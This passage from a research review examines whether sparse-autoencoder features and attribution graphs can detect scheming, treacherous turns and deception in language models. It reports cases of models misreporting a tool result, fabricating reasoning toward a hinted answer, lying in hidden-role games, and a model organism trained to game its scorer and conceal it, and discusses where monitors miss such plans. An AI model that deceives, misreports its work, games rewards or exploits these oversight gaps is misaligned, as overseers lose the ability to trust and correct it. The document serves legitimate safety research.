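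Those percentages include small effects. Across the 14 main configurations, 614 of the 1,400 candidates (44%) showed a large effect, 422 a smaller one, and 364 a negligible one. In the two Gemma 2 models, at most 8% showed a large effect. The paper also reports activity levels for one layer of Gemma 3 12B. The mean was 417 on ordinary text, 550 with the inserted tokens and 558 on reasoning text, so a few tokens raised it almost to the level for reasoning text. The medians were 26, 69 and 144, so the tokens raised the median only about a third of the way. Inserted tokens therefore explain much, but not all, of what the candidates respond to.

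### The search for counterexamples

A feature that is unaffected by a few inserted words might respond to reasoning or to a longer pattern of style. To distinguish these cases, Ma and colleagues used Google's language model Gemini 3 Pro to test up to 20 of the remaining candidates in each configuration. Gemini was given the passages and tokens that activated a feature most and generated a hypothesis about what the feature detects. It then wrote ordinary text that should activate the feature if the hypothesis was right, and reworded the reasoning passages so that they should not activate it.

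An ordinary text counted as a counterexample if it raised the feature's activity above half its maximum on the reasoning samples. A reworded passage counted only if the activity stayed below 5% of that maximum. Gemini wrote five of each per round for up to ten rounds, stopping early once three of each had succeeded.

None of the 248 features analysed in the main configurations met the criteria, and Gemini classed 236 of them with high confidence as false leads. None of the 126 additional features from the other eight configurations met the criteria either.

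Feature 14872, from layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, illustrates the search. One of the passages that activated it most is about dividing 17 candies between two children. The result is 8.5, followed by a remark that nobody can hand over half a candy. Other passages are about sharing erasers and bananas. Someone labelling the feature from these passages might well choose "division problems" or "reasoning about constraints".

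Gemini proposed that the feature responds to a narrator announcing the next steps, in phrases like "I need", "I should" and "I will". It wrote a passage about putting together a bookshelf, in which the narrator says "I first need to determine which board is the bottom piece", and the feature became strongly active. Gemini then reworded the candy problem to remove the narrator. The new version still splits 17 candies between two children without breaking any and arrives at 8 each with 1 left over, but the feature was almost inactive.

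The reworded division problem is stronger evidence against the feature representing reasoning than the bookshelf passage is. Someone who looks for pre-drilled holes to work out which board goes at the bottom is reasoning in the everyday sense, so a defender of the feature could say it was right to respond to the bookshelf passage. It is much harder to explain why a reasoning feature would stop responding to a division problem when it is reworded.

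### A steering test that points the other way

Ma and colleagues also amplified three features in Gemma 3 12B, using the same formula and strength as Galichin and colleagues. They measured accuracy on AIME 2024 and on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

| Feature amplified | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
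| 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

The paper describes these changes as minimal, but a fall from 37.9% to 13.6% is not minimal. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so the steered model was probably failing to give usable answers. The result shows that the intervention damaged the model, but it is weak evidence of what the feature represents at its normal strength.

The test also does not refute the gains that Galichin and colleagues reported, because they had chosen their features partly for raising a benchmark score, whereas Ma and colleagues took the three with the highest Cohen's d, in a different model. A more useful objection is that a gain would not prove that a feature represents reasoning. Amplifying a feature that responds to "wait" may make the model write "wait" more often. Since that word is usually followed by checking, the model then checks its work more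 and its score rises. Steering would then have improved the reasoning through a feature that represents only a word.

*Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) gives a reason to distrust the length of the reasoning as well. In another small version of R1, suppressing the most active features made continuations longer, with more signs of self-reflection but less information.

### How far the negative result reaches

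The criteria are strict, since Gemini had up to 50 attempts at each kind of counterexample and needed only three successes. A feature that sometimes activates on text without reasoning could fail this test and still be useful. The paper also doesn't describe a positive control, such as running the search on a feature known to track a meaning across different wordings, so it is hard to tell how many good features the search would reject. The same model proposed the explanation, wrote the counterexamples and made the final classification.

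Some of this strictness is still appropriate for a detector of treacherous turns. A model may express its plan in wording that nobody anticipated, and a capable schemer might choose its words to avoid detection.

The way Ma and colleagues chose the candidates is a more serious limitation. A perfect backtracking feature would be active in every passage with backtracking and in no others. If 5% of the reasoning passages contained backtracking, the feature's Cohen's d would be about 0.32, less than half the average among the candidates. It would also fail another of their conditions, that a feature rank a random reasoning passage above a random ordinary one at least 60% of the time. With ties split evenly, it would do so only 52.5% of the time. To qualify, it would have to be active in at least a fifth of all reasoning passages. The method therefore favours features that are active across most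 of a reasoning corpus, and style is what most passages in such a corpus have in common.

Short passages add to this bias. Sixty-four tokens are about fifty words, which is rarely enough for a chain of reasoning with several steps.

One result still supports Ma and colleagues. In the Gemma 3 models, only 11 to 32 of the top 100 features for mathematical reasoning were also among the top 100 for general questions. A feature that represents reasoning in general should appear in both lists.

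Another gap in most of these tests is that the models were reading reasoning someone else had written. For example, Ma and colleagues ran mathematical reasoning from Google's Gemini and DeepSeek-R1 through Gemma and Llama models. A feature that is active when a model works something out for itself might respond weakly, or not at all, when it reads another model's working. This matters a good deal because a treacherous turn would involve the model's own plan, and the tests could either understate or overstate how well these features would detect it.

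The type of SAE also matters. Ma and colleagues tested only SAEs that process one token at a time, while a chunk-level SAE in *Beyond Token Scale* detected most backtracking without its usual cue words. Wang and colleagues ran the same test for planning, causal explanation, conditional assumptions and induction, with 100 new passages for each relation. They also had a language model write versions that kept the cue words but removed the reasoning.

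Averaged over the two kinds of rewriting, the standard token-level SAE was right 46.6% of the time and the temporal one 25.9%. A feature that never activates would score 50%, because it would miss all the reasoning but raise no false alarms. Three versions of an SAE that both reconstructs a chunk and predicts its neighbour scored between 59 and 64%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the token-level SAEs, because the passages without reasoning had to include words that activated those SAEs' features, but even 64% is well short of what a detector would need.

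*Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) describes a different remedy. Its decoder receives all the earlier text, so the features need to encode only what each new reasoning step adds.

### Reasoning spread over many features

Reasoning may still be spread over many features, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge, and some evidence suggests that groups of features affect a model's answers.

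Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, ran five models on four sets of questions, once with written reasoning and once without. Unlike Chen and colleagues, they used the same SAE for both runs. When they took the features that were active at the answer in both runs and removed them from the run without reasoning, the probability of the answer fell substantially. Removing an equal number of other active features, chosen at random, had almost no effect.

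This is good evidence that the shared features affect the answer, but weaker evidence that they carry reasoning. The study included only questions on which the model gave the same answer both times, so some of the shared features may just represent that answer. Removing those features would make the answer less likely however the model had reached it. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* also reports that some shared features with a strong effect never appear as concepts in the written reasoning. An overseer would particularly want to read these features, but would first have to find out what they mean.

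Reasoning can be hard to find in SAE features even when a task contains no words that could serve as cues. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) studied a model that solves Sudoku puzzles, where the rules are known. It compared the features of a 2,048-feature SAE with properties of each cell, such as whether its digit already appears in the same row, column or box. A feature for one rule should match one property much better than any other. For most of the leading features, the best match was at most 1.3 times as strong as the second best. The SAE did not separate the rules into features of their own, although the properties overlap, since a wrong digit often breaks several rules at once, and the result comes from a single small dictionary.

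### What a "planning" or "scheming" label is worth

Feature 4510, from the same layer of Gemma 3 4B, shows how such a label could be wrong. According to Gemini's analysis, it detects the word "to" in expressions of purpose or necessity. "Planning" would be a natural label, because the feature was highly active on passages that work through what a task requires. Gemini's counterexamples included a cake recipe and a story in which the narrator has to hide before the guards come back.

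This feature would be active in the story, but also whenever an honest assistant explained what it needed to do next, which an agent on a long task does most of the time. An overseer who saw only the story could easily mislabel the feature as "planning to evade guards". The label would fit the passage, and steering might even make the model write more about plans.

Missed detections are a worse problem than false alarms, because the main reason for examining activations was to detect reasoning that a model doesn't write down. If a feature depends on the phrases people and models use when they plan out loud, it has nothing to respond to when the plan is unwritten. It would work best on written reasoning that states the plan in familiar terms, which an overseer could find by reading the text or searching for the same phrases.

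A "scheming" label would rest on less evidence than a "planning" label. Researchers have thousands of examples of reasoning and can check whether a feature still activates when the reasoning is reworded. For scheming, they have mostly fiction, discussion of AI risk, and models trained to misbehave, each with its own vocabulary. Comparing these examples with ordinary text could easily select features that respond to that vocabulary, and the same doubt applies to features labelled "deception". Before relying on one of these labels, researchers should at least add the words that most strongly activate the feature to transcripts of honest work, and reword known cases of scheming to remove them. If the alarm uses a group of features, the combined score needs the same two tests.

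## Tracing a computation across layers and tokens

A feature describes what a model represents at one layer and one token, so even an accurately labelled feature doesn't show how one step of a plan leads to the next. A scheming model and a model summarising a spy novel could have the same active features but differ in what those features cause. Researchers therefore try to trace which features activate others and which produce the next word.

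### Replacing layers with sparse parts

SAEs are poorly suited to tracing computations. Besides attention, each layer of a language model has a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's vector separately, using thousands of neurons. An SAE can split the vector that enters the MLP into features. But each neuron then adds up contributions from many features and applies a nonlinear function, so the effect of one feature depends on which others are active.

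A transcoder avoids this problem by imitating the MLP itself. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explored the idea in 2024. In simplified form, a transcoder reads the vector x that enters the MLP and predicts the vector y that comes out:

a = f(W_e x)

ŷ = W_d a

The code a is sparse, as in an SAE, but a transcoder is trained to make its output ŷ match y instead of x. Published comparisons differ on whether this produces a better dictionary. Shi and colleagues describe one on GPT-2 Small and two Pythia models in which transcoders matched or beat SAEs, but others rank them differently.

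*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If several layers in a row strengthen the same concept, one feature can represent the whole chain, which shortens the traced paths. On an analogy about capital cities, the average path from prompt to output had 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 when each layer had its own transcoder.

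Replacing all the MLPs with the transcoder gives a "replacement model". For an 18-layer research model, the replacement predicted the same next token as the original about half the time, on a test that excluded tokens the original predicted easily. That is too inaccurate to explain a particular answer, so the researchers correct the replacement for each prompt. They add back the transcoder's error at each layer and token as an "error node", and use the original model's attention patterns. The corrected version gives exactly the original's output on that prompt, but may use a different mechanism.

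### From Dallas to Austin

An attribution graph is a diagram of the corrected model at work on one prompt. It has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the most likely outputs. The edge from feature s to feature t has the weight

A = a_s × w

Here a_s is the activity of s on this prompt, and w is how strongly the direction that s writes feeds into t. Because attention is fixed, a feature's total input is the sum of its incoming edges.

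*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, using 30 million features. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The model could have memorised the link between the two cities, or it could have first worked out that Dallas is in Texas.

Some invented numbers show how a graph measures the importance of "Texas". Suppose a "Texas" feature with activation 2 feeds a "say Austin" feature with weight 0.9, and a "say a capital" feature with activation 1 feeds it with weight 1.2. Multiplying activation by weight gives edges of 1.8 and 1.2. If an error node contributes another 0.6, "Texas" supplies half of the input to "say Austin". Suppose the output "Austin" then gets 60% of its input from "say Austin", 20% directly from "Texas", 10% from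 "say a capital" and 10% from errors. The total influence of "Texas" on the output is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 50%. By the same calculation, "say a capital" has 30% and the errors have 20%.

Graphs can have millions of edges even for short prompts, so Ameisen and colleagues prune the nodes and edges with the least influence. Their default settings remove about nine in ten nodes and lose about 20% of the explained behaviour. People then read the pruned graph and group similar features by hand.

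The graph for the Dallas prompt contained the two-step path, from "Dallas" to "Texas" and from "Texas" and "capital" to "say Austin". It also contained a direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin", so Haiku seems to use a shortcut alongside the two-step reasoning.

Since the graph describes a substitute for Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues tested it by intervening in Haiku itself. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected "say a capital", and Haiku named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made Haiku continue with something other than a capital. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a matching prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

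The swap changed Haiku's answer to the one the graph predicts, which is strong evidence that Haiku uses an intermediate step. The rest of the graph is less certain. Lindsey and colleagues intervene on whole groups of features, usually at the layer where the effect is largest, and the way the intervention works guarantees some of its agreement with the graph. They therefore give the most weight to changes in the model's output.

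### A rhyme chosen before the line

The Dallas example involves several steps at a single point in the text, but a treacherous turn would require a model to prepare for something it will do later. The best-known evidence of such preparation comes from poetry. Researchers gave Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming couplet, and its second line ended in "a starving rabbit". Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that they had set out to show that the model does not plan, and expected it to look for a rhyme only at the end of the line.

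Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features there, Haiku wrote a different line that ended in "habit". The same kind of steering had no effect at any other token. The planned word also influenced the words before it. At "like", the "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which helped set up the ending.

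In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers injected features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and Haiku ended the line with the injected word 70% of the time. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports signs of the same plan in Claude Opus 4.6, found with a tool that describes activations in words. Steering towards "mouse" worked about half the time.

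These results show that researchers can read some of a model's plans before it carries them out, and can change what it does by changing the plan. But a rhyme is an easy case, because the plan covers only one line and aims at a single common word for which the transcoder has a feature. Researchers can also check their reading against what the model writes a few words later. A plan to wait until monitoring stops might not aim at any particular word, and overseers would want to know about it before the model's behavior could confirm it.

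Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they studied. In the others, Haiku may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder may have lacked the right features. An overseer who finds no sign of a treacherous plan would face the same uncertainty.

### A false report that was not planned

Tracing can also help distinguish a lie from an error. When Haiku adds 36 and 59, one path estimates the sum while another works out that it ends in 5. When asked how it got 95, Haiku responds that it added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. That explanation is false, but the model may have no access to its own method. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that it learned to explain arithmetic from human explanations and learned to do arithmetic separately.

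Haiku's written reasoning also didn't match its computation when the researchers gave it a difficult problem with a hint about the answer. The graph showed it working backwards from the hinted answer and making up an intermediate result that would lead there. This mismatch looks worse than the earlier one because this time the model shaped its reasoning to reach a chosen conclusion.

A case from 2026 shows how features and graphs can support different conclusions. Anthropic's safety report on Claude Opus 4.6 describes a test in which the model had to use a tool to solve a simple arithmetic problem. The right answer was 491, but the testers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model told the user that the tool had returned 491. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the model's instructions presented tool outputs as hidden from the user but told it to report results accurately.

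An SAE showed that features related to bugs and deception were active, so Anthropic investigated whether Opus 4.6 was trying to deceive the user. The attribution graph suggested a simpler explanation. The model had already calculated the answer while reading the question, and an "ends in 91" feature was active there. An "ends in 92" feature was active on the tool's result. When the model wrote its answer, it attended to both, but more strongly to its own earlier calculation, and the answer it gave ended in 91.

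The deception features became active only after the model had written the wrong report. A language model computes the activations at each token from that token and earlier ones, so features that first appear after "491" can't have caused the model to write it. The tool that describes activations in words likewise produced references to deception at the misreported answer but not before it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the model registered a discrepancy and had not planned to deceive.

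Opus 4.6 caused a false belief about what the tool had returned, but nothing in the graph suggests it did so to serve a goal. If the model had been lying, we would expect representations related to the user or to concealment to have been active before the answer and to have helped produce it. An alarm based only on deception features would have flagged this as a lie. Those features were a useful reason to investigate, but the graph was needed to find out what had happened.

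Writing "491" looks like an error, but the model's failure to correct it is harder to excuse. After the false report, another language model trained to describe activations produced the phrase "The assistant is about to complete a deceptive response." When Anthropic had Opus 4.6 write the user's next message, it wrote doubts such as "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?" The model therefore seems to have recognised that its report was false, but it still didn't mention the conflict.

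### Transcoders applied to secret-keeping

Lim, Leow and Chia (July 2026), in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, used attribution graphs to look directly for the mechanism of deception. They studied Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with ready-made transcoders for each layer. Each of their 100 prompts contained a secret string such as "xhf2l1jk", an instruction to keep it hidden, and a user's request for it. The wording of the instruction varied. They counted a response as deceptive if the model withheld the string.

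To find relevant features, they started from words such as "private" and "hidden" in the prompt and followed the edges towards the output, noting features for secrecy, concealment and negation. They kept a feature if steering it changed the model from withholding the string to revealing it, or the reverse. They ended up with 112 features, though some appear more than once. One feature in layer 8 is listed as "secret", "secrets/confidentiality" and "secrets and confidentiality".

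They then steered the ten features that occurred most often. Suppressing them made the model reveal the string in every case where it had withheld it. Amplifying them made it withhold the string in 21% of the cases where it had revealed it, but also made it reveal the string in half of the cases where it had withheld it. Two features, "obscuring information" and "secrets/confidentiality", each fed into six of the ten. Suppressing these two made the model reveal the string in every case, compared with an average of 45.8% for other pairs from the top ten. Amplifying them made it withhold the string in 17.3% of cases, compared with 3.7%.

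The results suggest that a few features strongly affect whether this model keeps a secret, but they provide little evidence about strategic deception. A model can follow an instruction to protect a password without causing any false belief, for example by honestly answering "I can't share that." The prompts also tell the model to keep something hidden, so features for hiding would be active whatever the model did next.

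The comparison with other features also has a flaw. Lim and colleagues multiplied each feature's activity by six or by minus four, so a feature with no activity on a prompt stayed at zero. They had chosen the top ten for being active on most prompts, between 55 and 95 of the 100, while the control groups came from the rest of the list and would often have been inactive. Some of the difference may therefore come from how often the features were active.

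Lim and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one model at one steering strength and that selecting features by hand could introduce bias. They hope the approach will help detect malicious behaviour early. Testing whether it does would require cases where a model misleads someone for its own purposes, and honest cases that involve as much secrecy.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from those successes. They warn that the method would quite likely miss an important computation in a safety audit, and that finding nothing should only slightly reduce the suspicion that a model is dangerous. Suppose a graph reveals a hidden plan in a quarter of the cases where one exists, and never raises a false alarm. If an overseer starts out thinking there is a 10% chance of a hidden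 plan, a graph that shows none should lower that estimate only to 7.7%.

Reconstruction error is one reason a traced graph can miss part of a computation. In Haiku, the largest transcoder left 21.7% of the MLP outputs unexplained, even with an average of 235 active features per token. The gap can look larger in a graph because error nodes have no inputs, so any path traced back to one stops there. In a representative graph from the 18-layer model, 61% of the influence on the output led back to the words of the prompt, and the other 39% ended in error nodes.

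Unusual text makes this worse. Ameisen and colleagues traced Haiku's refusal of a malware request written in scrambled spelling. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't tell what had led to the refusal. *What is the functional role of SAE errors* also reports that these nodes carry a considerable share of the causal influence, especially on complex or rare prompts, and a treacherous turn could well involve prompts of both kinds.

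Because the attention pattern is fixed, the graph also shows what information moved between tokens but not why. When Haiku was asked in which year the Second World War ended and chose option B, 1945, the graph showed that it had drawn on a feature marking option B, but not how it had recognised that option as the right one. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* published a method for explaining attention in terms of features. This matters in the rigged-tool case, where the answer depended on which of two earlier places the model attended to more.

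Graphs normally also leave out inactive features. Haiku declines by default to answer questions about people, but features for familiar names switch off its "can't answer" features. Explaining why it answered requires knowing about these inactive features, which have no node in the graph. A treacherous turn could work similarly if a belief that nobody is watching switched off a habit of restraint. Researchers can look for such features by comparing two similar prompts, but they need to guess which comparison will reveal them.

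A graph may omit a step that the model takes. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this with a tiny network with four inputs, a, b, c and d. The first layer checks whether a differs from b and whether c differs from d, and the second layer checks whether both are true. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced the network's output perfectly without using any features in the second layer. It had learned a lookup table from the inputs to the answer, so its graph showed one step instead of two. Separate transcoders for each layer recovered both steps.

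The sparsity penalty favours such shortcuts because it depends on the combined length of all the directions a feature writes. A feature that writes a direction of length 1 to each of four layers has a combined length of √4, or 2, while four separate features that each write to one layer would have a total of 4.

Something similar may happen in real models. When Gemma 2 2B continues the text of a standard software licence with the word "sell", separate transcoders show general features for lists of verbs, which also respond to other texts. The cross-layer version shows mostly direct links from the licence's words, as if the model had only memorised the text. Nobody knows the true mechanism, so the cross-layer graph could be right. Losing intermediate steps would be serious for a detector, because a graph that led straight from a request to a harmful action might leave out the model's conclusion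 that nobody would check.

### From tens of words to thousands

A trained person can sometimes spot the key mechanism in a graph in under ten minutes, and usually understands the graph overall within one to two hours, not counting follow-up tests. In 2025, Anthropic estimated that a prompt of only tens of words takes a few hours of work. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report that several groups have since rebuilt the method, and that an open library supports small Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. This makes graphs easier to produce, but someone still has to interpret them.

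Each graph explains the choice of one output token. If an agent writes 5,000 tokens while working on a task, explaining them all would take 5,000 graphs. At one hour per graph, a person would need about two and a half years of full-time work to read them. The graphs would also grow as the text gets longer. With around 100 active features per token, a 20-token prompt has 2,000 feature nodes and about 2 million possible pairs, while a 5,000-token text has 500,000 nodes and about 125 billion pairs.

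More computing power and AI readers could reduce the labour. But in a long task, a plan also spans many outputs. An agent might write a harmless-looking note early on and act on it 3,000 tokens later. The graph for the action could lead back to the note's words, but explaining why the agent wrote the note would take another graph, and someone would have to realise that the two graphs are related.

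The practical alternative is to trace only a few tokens. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) traces selected tokens in written reasoning and builds a compact graph for each sentence. Anthropic similarly chose the rigged-tool transcript after automated tests had found the false reports. Both approaches need some evidence of which text to examine. A model that is still cooperating may not make a false statement for overseers to start from, so they would have to choose tokens using features or other signals in its activations.

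## Deception features tested on models that lie

An overseer who uses deception features to choose which tokens to trace needs those features to be active when a model lies. Several groups have tested this by getting models to lie and then examining or steering the models' features. The results look contradictory, partly because the experiments often mix three different questions together.

There are three separate questions about deception features. The first is whether they carry a signal, meaning that they differ, alone or together, between lies and honest statements. The second is whether someone who searched the labels for "deception" would find the features that differ. The third is whether changing a feature changes whether the model lies. In the rigged-tool case, Claude Opus 4.6's deception features carried a signal and had suitable labels, but they did not cause the false report.

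### Searching for features by label

*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma et al., 2025) adapted the party game Secret Hitler into a situation where lying is the easiest way to win. Each model read an invented transcript of a game in its sixth round. The model was secretly the Fascist Leader and would win if the other players elected it president, but two of them demanded to know whether it was a Liberal or a Fascist. Under the stated rules, lying in speeches was banned, but nobody enforced the ban.

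All 38 models lied at least once. Grok 3 had the lowest rate, with 2 lies in 10 trials. Some models wrote down their reasons, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasoned that it could lie because the system had no way to check. These lies count as strategic deception, but the goal they served came from the prompt, which told the models to play ruthlessly and care only about winning. With between 2 and 30 trials per model, the experiment shows that models will lie in this game but gives little evidence of how often each one does.

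DeLeeuw and colleagues used a Gemma 2 model and a public SAE with about 16,000 features, and searched its feature labels for words such as "deception" and "manipulation". Features labelled "deception and betrayal", "falsehoods in political speech", "deception and manipulation" and "misinformation in news contexts" stayed inactive in most of the lies. Only a feature for secrecy in interactions was reliably active. That feature may not track lying at all, because every player in a hidden-role game has something to keep secret, and the paper reports no comparison with honest players.

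The same features were also mostly inactive on examples of a simulated stock trader hiding its use of insider information from its manager. GPT-4 had told those lies in an earlier study, and Gemma was only reading them. The examples therefore test whether a feature responds to another model's deception rather than Gemma's own, and a feature could respond to either one without responding to the other.

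It is not very surprising that the labelled features stayed inactive, because a lie in this game is a sentence like "I am a Liberal", which an honest Liberal would also say. A feature whose label comes from passages about political falsehoods may respond to the subject of lying, which a liar has good reason to avoid. A feature with an unrelated label could still have been active in every lie. Because DeLeeuw and colleagues started from the labels, this part of their work is evidence against the labels but doesn't show whether the SAE contained a signal of lying.

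### Choosing features by example

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Among Us*, used a different game and chose their features differently. In their text version of Among Us, five crewmates carry out tasks on a spaceship while two impostors try to kill them without being caught. After a body is found, the players discuss who the killer is and vote. The prompts gave each model its role, its mission and the rules, but no examples of how to deceive.

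The researchers examined Llama 3.3 70B with an SAE from Goodfire. To pick features, they took factual questions with right and wrong answers, told the model to pretend to be honest or dishonest, and looked for the features that differed most between the two. They then tested ten of these features on the game, which they had not used to select them.

| Feature label (shortened) | AUROC, impostor against crewmate |
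|---|---|
| The assistant should embody honesty | 0.967 |
| Acts of deception and dishonesty | 0.851 |
| Discussion of manipulation or fraud | 0.675 |
| Misleading claims in harmful content | 0.638 |
| The assistant explaining that it can't deceive | 0.526 |
| Four others, on facts, limitations, humility and transparency | 0.500 each |
| Contexts involving deception or lying | 0.182 |

Two of the features worked very well, but their labels would not have been enough to pick them out. The feature for contexts involving deception or lying scored crewmates higher than impostors, so an alarm based on it would mostly have flagged crewmates. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso suggest that it may respond to the analysis of deception, which fits the game, since crewmates try to work out who is lying. A feature that was never active would score exactly 0.5, as four of the features did.

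Labels can also mislead on much simpler subjects. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) looked for the best single feature for deciding whether a historical figure was male, and the winning feature's label described references to female individuals. The feature is useful for the task, but someone searching the labels for "male" would miss it.

The high scores in the game have a serious limitation because they measure how well a feature separates impostors from crewmates, and impostors sometimes tell the truth to gain trust. Suppose each group makes 100 statements, half of the impostors' statements are lies, and the crewmates never lie. A feature that tracks only the role would rank every lie above all 100 crewmate statements and level with the impostors' 50 true statements. Counting each tie as half, its AUROC for detecting lies would be (100 + 25)/150, or 0.83, even though it cannot tell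 an impostor's lies from the same impostor's true statements.

The role is also written in the prompt, and Golechha and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that their methods could be picking up words associated with impostors and crewmates rather than deception. Newer data can separate these two explanations. *Telling FIBS* (2026) includes 1,673 statements from Werewolf, a similar game, for each combination of honest or deceptive role and true or false statement. On this balanced set, a feature that tracks only the role would score 0.5 at detecting lies, no better than chance.

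### How much of the signal the features keep

An SAE might also lose the signal when it splits the activation into features. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) tested this by training the same classifiers on raw activations and on SAE features, both from layer 31 of Gemma 2 27B. It used an SAE with 131,072 features and 1,000 training examples from a dataset of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations.

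They then tested the classifiers on four kinds of lie from an existing benchmark. In the convincing game, a model follows an instruction to persuade the user of something false about itself, such as that it is human. In the gender secret, a model trained to know the user's gender and keep it secret denies knowing it. The other two put the model under pressure to cause harm. In one, it gives a multiple-choice answer it believes is wrong, and in the other, it denies knowing how to do something dangerous.

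The table shows AUROCs for logistic regression, the simplest standard classifier. It also shows a ceiling, which Moustafa and colleagues measured by training a new classifier on half of each test set and scoring it on the other half. For the ceiling, they read the activations after a follow-up question asking whether the last response was deceptive, with the answer "No" already filled in.

| Kind of lie | Raw activations | SAE features | Ceiling, raw | Ceiling, SAE |
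|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Gender secret | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Wrong choice under harm pressure | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| False denial under harm pressure | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

The SAE features do about as well as the raw activations or slightly worse, and the ceilings are nearly the same. This is good evidence that the SAE kept most of the signal these classifiers can use. The larger problem is that a classifier trained on one set of lies hardly works on others, whether it uses SAE features or raw activations. The ceilings are optimistic, though, because a classifier trained on part of a test set can also learn that set's typical wording.

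Moustafa and colleagues mention one exception, that SAE features improved some scores under pressure to cause harm. For wrong choices, only two of the seven methods improved, each by 0.01 in AUROC, and for false denials all seven scored lower. At a fixed threshold, two methods caught more of the false denials, one going from 20% to 36%, but others caught fewer. The largest gain in AUROC from SAE features was in the convincing game, where a classifier based on the difference between two averages rose from 0.53 to 0.63. The paper includes no significance tests, so the exception may be noise.

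The scores below 0.5 mean that the classifier tended to rank honest answers as more deceptive than false denials. The effect was stronger in raw activations from Mistral Small 3.1, where most classifiers scored between 0.12 and 0.19. Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the model represents fabrications and false denials in opposite ways. A simpler possibility is that a false denial of dangerous knowledge resembles a cautious, honest refusal. In either case, a detector tuned on ordinary lies could misclassify a new kind of lie with high confidence.

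Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for deception, also included SAE features in a 2025 comparison. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), logistic regression did best in that comparison at distinguishing deceptive responses from unrelated text.

### Differences that come from the wording

Another experiment by DeLeeuw and colleagues seems to show a much clearer signal. They wrote 149 prompts that tempted a simulated trader to use insider information, then used fixed rules to sort the answers into those that made the trade, those that found it but didn't make it, and those that refused. Trades and refusals formed separate clusters when they plotted the feature activity, both with a labelled SAE for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and with an unlabelled one for a 70-billion-parameter model. They conclude that features taken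 together can separate deceptive from compliant answers even where the deception labels fail.

The labels of the most distinctive features suggest that they track trading content rather than deception. They were quantity fields in structured data, securities market regulation, financial trading transactions, and trade execution code. Features like these would separate an order for shares from a refusal whether or not anyone was deceived. In the scenario the prompts came from, the deception happens after the trade, when the trader reports to its manager. The features were also picked from about 65,000 using only 149 prompts, with no reported test on new prompts.

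An independent researcher found a signal in a setting closer to scheming, using a model organism based on Llama 3.3 70B. Its makers had trained it to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers and to hide that it did so. The data contained 3,573 prompts, each with one reply that conceals the objective and one that admits it. The researcher ran each reply through the model, averaged the activations at layer 50 over the reply's tokens, and passed the average through an SAE with 65,536 features.

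Forty-three features differed between the two kinds of reply, at a threshold where chance alone would produce about 0.05 on average. One of the five example features misses that threshold, and the other four pass it, one by more than twenty orders of magnitude.

The difference disappeared when the researcher averaged over the whole conversation. Both replies to a prompt follow the same text, so if the reply makes up a tenth of the tokens, averaging over all of them shrinks the difference to a tenth. Variation between prompts then hides it, especially because the published code compares the two groups of replies without matching them by prompt. Anyone using a detector with this weakness would need to know in advance which tokens to check.

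Much of what remains is a matter of style. One feature responds to praise for the question ("That's an excellent question") followed by a change of subject, and another to stock phrases such as "As an AI language model". To see how much of this came from the deceptive training, the researcher ran the same replies through the original Llama model, which has no hidden objective. The feature for praise and deflection still showed half the difference it had shown in the deceptively trained model (0.020 compared with 0.040), and the one for stock phrases showed about an eighth. A third feature showed a difference only in the deceptively trained model, which makes it the most promising of the three, but the write-up doesn't describe what activates it.

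Even that feature may not reflect a decision to conceal. The model was reading finished replies without the questions, and its training data marks the concealing replies as preferred. The feature might therefore respond to the kind of text the model had learned to favour. The researcher makes no claim about causes.

A control in the same experiment matters more for treacherous turns. The concealment features responded when a reply hid the objective, but they showed no difference between the replies in about 57,000 pairs where only one pursued the objective by exploiting the scoring system.

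### Comparing belief with explanation

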